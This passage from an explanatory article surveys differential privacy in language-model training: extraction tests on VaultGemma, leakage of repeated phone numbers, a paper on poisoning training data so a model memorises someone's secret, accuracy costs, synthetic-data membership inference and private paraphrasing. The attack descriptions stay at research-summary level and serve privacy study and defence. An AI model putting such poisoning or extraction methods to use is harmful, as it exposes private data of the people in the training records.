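These results do not conflict with the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. Just five copies of a passage raise ε from 2 to 10, which allows them to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. The true number of copies is probably much higher, because VaultGemma's dataset of 13 trillion tokens is many times larger than the Pile. Diwan and colleagues could not count the copies because they had no access to that dataset. The results would be alarming only if the model had reproduced unpredictable passages that appeared once in its training data.

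The results show that DP gave repeated text little protection. VaultGemma's exact rate was about 30% lower than the rates for Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large. Much of the extracted text was probably harmless. One passage was a snippet that web developers paste into their pages to load a common code library, including its random-looking security code. But a model that can recall a code found on thousands of web pages could also recall an account number repeated in a long enough chain of quoted emails.

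Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts, such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. Two of the answers matched real people's public details. They caution that this doesn't prove memorisation, because they could not check whether those details were in the training data.

### Fifty copies of a telephone number

In November 2026, Noor, Lyu and Jiang published a more controlled test of repetition, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. They trained each model three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The attacker prompted the models with the text that came before each address or number.

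The table shows how many secrets each model revealed, out of 2,400 attempts (800 secrets in each of three training runs).

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 364 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 218 | 0 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 109 | 0 |

Clipping limits how far each copy of a secret can move the weights, but fifty copies move them in much the same direction, so their effects add up. With clipping alone, Llama leaked almost none of the secrets that appeared ten times or fewer, but 39% of those with 20 copies and all of those with 50. At 50 copies, clipping raised Gemma 3's leak rate from 62% to 83%. In the medical experiment by Zhao and colleagues, DP-SGD also protected heavily repeated records. Clipping might have explained much of that protection, but the clipping-only results suggest that the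 noise is essential.

Private pretraining also does not protect data that a developer adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

As in the medical experiment, the guarantee can't explain why DP-SGD worked on so many copies. At 50 copies the group's ε is 250. With δ = 10⁻⁵ for a single copy, the formula from Vu and colleagues gives the group a δ above 1 once there are four or more copies. Tighter accounting doesn't give a useful limit either.

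The experimental evidence is fairly strong for models of this size. Noor and colleagues also found no leaks when they sampled ten answers per secret, or when they repeated the main test at ε = 3 and ε = 8. But the main test included only 960 attempts on secrets with 50 copies, so its result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.3%, and the attempts were not fully independent. The researchers warn that larger models or better prompts might reveal more. VaultGemma reproduced repeated text from its pretraining, probably because some of that text had far more than 50 copies.

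### An attack that is said to defeat private training

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that DP, as developers now use it, does not stop their attack. The attacker adds crafted text to the training data to make the model memorise someone else's secret, which the attacker has never seen. In their tests with ordinary training, the attack led every language model to give at least 92 of the 100 target secrets a probability above 10%.

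DP-SGD stopped the poisoned model from writing out the secret. The team then tried an indirect attack, in which the model scores a list of candidate secrets and the attacker looks for one whose scores stand out from those of similar candidates. They tested it on a single nine-digit number in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters.

The right number ranked first in only two of the six noise settings. In both, the team had added so little noise that they report ε as infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the number was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50. Its score was below the average for the false candidates, so the attack had not identified it.

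Under the post-processing rule, differential privacy's guarantee for a model's weights also covers anything calculated from them, including patterns in the model's loss on any text. Al Mamun and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that it limits each record's influence on the weights but not on the "geometric structure" of the loss. The guarantee also holds if an attacker controls, and can poison, every other training record. If a secret number occurs in one record and could be any of a billion values, an attacker with 100 guesses has at most about a 0.2% chance of finding it at ε = 10, plus a small allowance for δ. A short list of candidates would make the attack easier, but only because the attacker would already know most of the secret.

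The paper's results are a useful warning that private training can make a model much worse at predicting new text. At ε = 10, the unpoisoned model's loss on new text was 4.77, compared with 0.68 when there was almost no noise. A developer might reduce the noise until the model works well again and still advertise it as trained with DP-SGD. The attack succeeded with a noise multiplier (the σ in DP-SGD) of 0.001 or less, whereas Google used 0.61 for VaultGemma.

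### Computing costs and lost capability

Private training takes a lot of computing power because developers must compute a separate gradient for every example and use very large batches to outweigh the noise. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its specialised chips. Each step processed about 530 million tokens, and the whole run about 53 trillion, equivalent to four passes over the dataset. The privacy guarantee protects individual sequences, and the team kept these short partly to save computing power for large batches.

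Google's researchers also found that, for a given amount of computing power, private training works best with a much smaller model than ordinary training does. Raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computing power.

They compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested the same three models for factual errors. They asked each model to write encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into separate claims and had another language model check each claim against the corresponding Wikipedia article.

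| Percentage correct | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so DP may not account for the whole gap. But Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data as VaultGemma and twice the parameters, also did much better on the articles, scoring 49.4% and 50.3%. On the science articles, VaultGemma did only about as well as GPT-2. Wikipedia's editors created those articles after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have.

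Fine-tuning with DP also reduces accuracy. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2. VaultGemma fell to 32.4%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give. These losses are probably larger than careful private training would cause, because the researchers used the same batches of 64 examples for all three methods to keep the comparison fair.

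### Rare facts and invented ones

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 355 about AI or science that were not in its pretraining data. The AI articles covered products that didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. On these topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about them. On science articles, where pretraining had already covered some of the material, DP lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in pretraining.

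The privately trained models wrote articles that sounded as confident as those from models trained without DP but contained more false claims, rather than omitting facts they had not learned. Human reviewers confirmed this for the better articles, rating 51% of the claims true without DP and 43% at ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, some of which are wrong. In a hospital, such a model could give a plausible but incorrect dose.

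They then measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They trained the original small GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even after 900 exposures. The real thresholds are probably lower, because each pass contained only about 580 examples and DP-SGD needs far more data to work well.

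Noor and colleagues found the same effect and counted it as a success. Their private models failed to learn a telephone number that appeared 50 times, but DP-SGD cannot distinguish a telephone number from a useful fact. A hospital would want its model to learn that goatskin drums can carry anthrax, but not that Jane Doe caught it from one. If each fact appears in only one record, private training suppresses both. Someone who rewrites the records can delete the private fact and keep the useful one, provided that they recognise which is which.

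## Combining rewriting with a formal guarantee

Rewriting and private training tend to fail on different secrets. A rewriter may miss a rare fact that appears in a single record, but DP-SGD's guarantee is strongest for such facts. The guarantee weakens when many records repeat a secret, though software can often find and delete a repeated account number. Some researchers therefore favour using both. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, urges developers who rely on an ε between 1 and 10 to also preprocess their training data and audit the result. Whether such a combination keeps its guarantee depends on the order of the steps and on what the rewriter reads.

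### Rewriting before private training

Suppose a hospital rewrites each of 10,000 records without using the others, then trains a model on the results with DP-SGD at ε = 2. Removing Jane Doe's record would not change how the other 9,999 are rewritten. The rewritten datasets with and without her record therefore differ in one record, which makes them neighbours, so the guarantee of ε = 2 covers her original record. If the rewriter makes random choices, the same argument works for each possible set of choices. The guarantee holds even if the rewriter leaves every name in place.

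A good rewriter adds protection where the formal guarantee is weakest, which is for information repeated across records. If 50 emails contain the same account number, a guarantee of ε = 5 per email weakens to ε = 250 for the number. Software that blanks out all but one copy restores ε = 5, but software that doesn't recognise the number's format will probably miss all 50. Zhao and colleagues tested rewriting and DP-SGD separately, so their experiment doesn't show how much combining them would help.

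Each original record should also produce only one rewritten record. A developer who trains on five paraphrases of each record raises ε from 2 to as much as 10, unless the training treats the five as a single unit.

The guarantee can fail if the rewriter uses other records. Suppose the software deletes any disease that fewer than 50 records mention, and exactly 50 mention anthrax. Without Jane's record, the count drops to 49, and the software deletes anthrax from the other 49 records. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, each of those 49 changes counts as a removal and an addition. Jane's own removal brings the total to 99 steps, so the simple limit for her rises from ε = 2 to 99 × 2, or 198. The hospital could instead add noise to the counts so that they satisfy DP, and add their ε to the total.

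Training the rewriter on the private records causes a similar problem. If a hospital fine-tunes its name-removal software on its own files, each file can affect how the software rewrites the others. The hospital should use invented or public examples instead, or fine-tune the software with DP. The software can still replace an account number with the same false number everywhere without comparing records if it calculates the replacement from the original number and a secret key.

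Ordinary training software can also make records depend on one another. To save computing power, developers often pack several short texts into one training sequence, and some programs group similar texts together. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard DP fine-tuning software, because otherwise developers have to adjust the privacy calculation.

### Rewriting after private training

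Under the post-processing rule, a developer can rewrite anything that a DP procedure has produced, as long as the rewriter doesn't consult the private data again. Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation*, use this rule to repair the clumsy language that DP-SGD can cause, such as "has apo to patients" for "has apologised to patients". Their method has three stages:

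1. Have a small public model generate practice examples, filter out the bad ones, and train a second model on the rest.
2. Fine-tune the second model on the private data with DP-SGD, at ε = 8.
3. Have this model generate new examples, filter them for grammar and consistency, and train it further on those that pass.

Only the second stage uses private data, so the final model keeps the guarantee of ε = 8. It made 84% fewer language errors than a model trained with DP-SGD alone. But Ngong and colleagues used batches of four for private training, far smaller than DP-SGD normally needs, so better private training might have left fewer errors to fix.

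Checking the output against the original records would break the privacy guarantee. Suppose a hospital deletes every synthetic record that contains a real patient's name. If the generator often invents people named Jane Doe and none appear in the released data, a reader can infer that Jane Doe is a patient. A developer who wants to keep the synthetic records that most resemble the real ones must make that selection differentially private too. For a total ε of 10, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using 9 for training the generator and 1 for the selection.

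| Order of work | Guarantee for an original record |
|---|---|
| Rewrite each record separately, then train with DP-SGD | The same as for DP-SGD alone |
| Rewrite records by comparing them, then train with DP-SGD | Weaker, and possibly meaningless |
| Train a generator with DP-SGD, then rewrite its output | The same as for the generator |
| Rewrite with a DP method, then train as usual | The ε of the rewriting |
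| Rewrite without DP, then train as usual | None |

### Synthetic records from a private generator

A developer who wants to share text, not just a model, can train a generator with DP-SGD and release records sampled from it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the developer puts a short label, such as "positive restaurant review", before each private text and fine-tunes a pretrained model to continue from the label. The developer then gives the model only the labels and samples as many new texts as needed, with no further privacy loss. The developer can withhold the generator so that outsiders can't query it.

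The guide finds that this method almost always gives the best text, provided the developer has tens of thousands of private records and enough computing power. It advises against the method for fewer than 5,000 records. It calls ε ≤ 1 strong protection and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, but says that large language models can't currently produce useful text at ε ≤ 1. Private generators tend to produce texts shorter than the originals, and most research has covered only texts of up to a few hundred tokens, shorter than many discharge letters.

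The stated ε may also be too low. The usual calculation assumes the software picks each record independently for every batch, as in the description of DP-SGD above. Most software instead shuffles the records and works through them in order, which can make the true ε up to four times the calculated one.

A hospital with few records could use private evolution instead, which combines rewriting with DP in a different way:

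1. Ask a public language model to invent some patient records.
2. Let each real record vote for the invented one it most resembles.
3. Add noise to the vote totals and keep the invented records with the most votes.
4. Have the model reword those records to create more candidates, and vote again.

In private evolution, the language model is never given a real record, so Jane's goatskin drum could appear in its output only if the model generated it by chance. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend the method for datasets of under 1,000 records or for ε below 1. But the developer must know enough about the records to write good prompts, and the method works poorly in fields that are poorly covered by the public model's training data.

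### What synthetic text reveals without DP

A developer could skip DP and sample from an ordinary generator, reasoning that no synthetic record corresponds to a real person. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much such text reveals about its source in *The Canary's Echo*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 43,296 extracts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. They planted each canary 12 times and generated as many synthetic texts as there were originals.

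The attacker sees only the synthetic text and wants to know whether a particular canary was in the training data. The best attack counts how often pairs of words occur together in the synthetic text and calculates how probable this makes the canary. It then compares the result with text from four similar generators, half of them trained on the canary. These are the results for canaries that looked like ordinary reviews or articles:

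| | AUC, synthetic text only | AUC, access to the model | Detected from synthetic text | Detected from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.91 | 10% | 15% |
| News articles | 0.68 | 0.99 | 5% | 94% |

The detection rates are measured at a threshold that wrongly flags one in every hundred canaries that were not in the training data. The paper's introduction gives slightly lower AUCs for the synthetic text, 0.71 and 0.66.

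Synthetic text therefore leaks private data, but much less than the model that generated it. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the text as through the model. The synthetic text rarely repeated even four consecutive words of a canary, so a search for copied passages would have found almost none. The experiment measured membership inference, not extraction, and the attacker knew all the private data except the canaries, so it provides little evidence about whether someone without that knowledge could recover a secret.

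Auditors of synthetic text need different canaries. The model memorised strings of random words best, but it hardly ever reproduced them when prompted for a film review, and the attack on the synthetic text did little better than chance. Canaries that began like a normal review and ended strangely were easier to detect. An auditor who planted only random account numbers could conclude that the synthetic text was safe and miss the leakage from ordinary-looking records.

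### A guarantee for each paraphrase

Developers can also make the paraphrasing itself private. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) proposes DP-Prompt, which prompts a language model to paraphrase a document and picks each token much as the DP version of PrivFill does. It clips the next-token scores to a fixed range, from b₁ to b₂, then draws a token at random, weighting each by e^(score/T). A higher temperature T makes the choice more random.

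*DP-GTR* (2025) sets out the proof in a few lines. A token's probability is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Replacing the document with any other can change the token's weight by a factor of at most e^((b₂ − b₁)/T), and the sum by at most the same factor. Each token therefore has an ε of 2(b₂ − b₁)/T, and for a paraphrase of n tokens

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T

Meisenbacher and Matthes clipped their small model's scores to between −19.23 and 7.48, a range of 26.71. At a temperature of 1.5, each token then has an ε of 35.6, and a 100-token paraphrase has an ε of about 3,560. Their strictest setting, which made blog posts almost unreadable, had an ε of 25 per token, or 2,500 for 100 tokens. To reach ε = 8 for the whole paraphrase, the temperature would have to be about 668. The highest-scoring next word would then be at most 4% more likely than the lowest-scoring one, so the output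 would be close to random words.

In DP-SGD, the noise only has to hide one record among many. A DP paraphrase comes from a single document, so the noise has to hide the content that the paraphrase is supposed to keep. In return, the author can paraphrase the document on their own device and doesn't have to trust whoever collects it.

The best results for DP-Prompt came without a usable guarantee. With GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, paraphrased film reviews kept their sentiment. An attacker trained on the original reviews became 54% worse at identifying who wrote them, but one trained on paraphrases became only 10% worse. OpenAI didn't provide the model's scores, so Utpala and colleagues couldn't clip them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can store only numbers of limited size, but a range that large would give an enormous ε. They also acknowledge that sending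 private documents to another company defeats the purpose of the method.

With clipping and an open model, Flan-T5, the same temperature nearly prevented author identification (F1 score of 0.13), but a classifier could barely tell positive reviews from negative ones (0.52). Choosing only among the 40 most likely tokens makes the text more useful but removes the guarantee, because it gives every other token a probability of zero.

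Utpala and colleagues designed DP-Prompt to paraphrase text so that it hides who wrote it, and they warn that postcodes and bank details may remain in the result. An ε in the thousands is too large to rule out any extraction. A developer who trains a model on these paraphrases would therefore have to test it for leaks, as with ordinary rewriting.

### A guarantee for listed secrets only

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that protects only the secrets a developer has listed, rather than everything in a record. Its example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own software and doesn't want one team's investment methods to reach another. Because the company owns the data, it can decide how much risk to accept for each secret. It states how likely an attacker is to guess the secret without the model,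 and the highest chance of success it will tolerate with the model.

The method gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1. It keeps the total weight as high as possible while capping the combined weight of the examples containing each secret, with lower caps for more sensitive secrets. DP-SGD then samples examples in proportion to their weights and adds enough noise to meet every secret's privacy target. Without the weighting, the most repeated secret would determine the noise for the whole dataset.

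Ganesh and colleagues tested this on the abstracts of 1.7 million scientific papers. They treated 100,000 uncommon words as secrets, each appearing in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. Compared with running DP-SGD on all the data, the weighting reduced the noise needed by a factor of about eight and the model's loss on new text by about 7.5%. However, to imitate a larger dataset, they used a tenth of the noise that the stated protection requires for the real dataset.

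The guarantee assumes that the company has listed every secret and every example that contains it. A secret missing from the list gets only whatever protection the noise happens to provide. The guarantee also treats the existence and location of each secret as public, so it doesn't prevent membership inference. That may suit a trading company, but a patient may want to hide that a clinic has a file on her.

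Once a hospital has found every copy of an account number, deleting them is simpler and safer than adding noise. Noise is more useful for secrets that a developer can't delete without losing what the model needs to learn, such as a trading algorithm spread across many files. Ganesh and colleagues think identifying the secrets may be the hardest part of using their definition, and leave it to future research.
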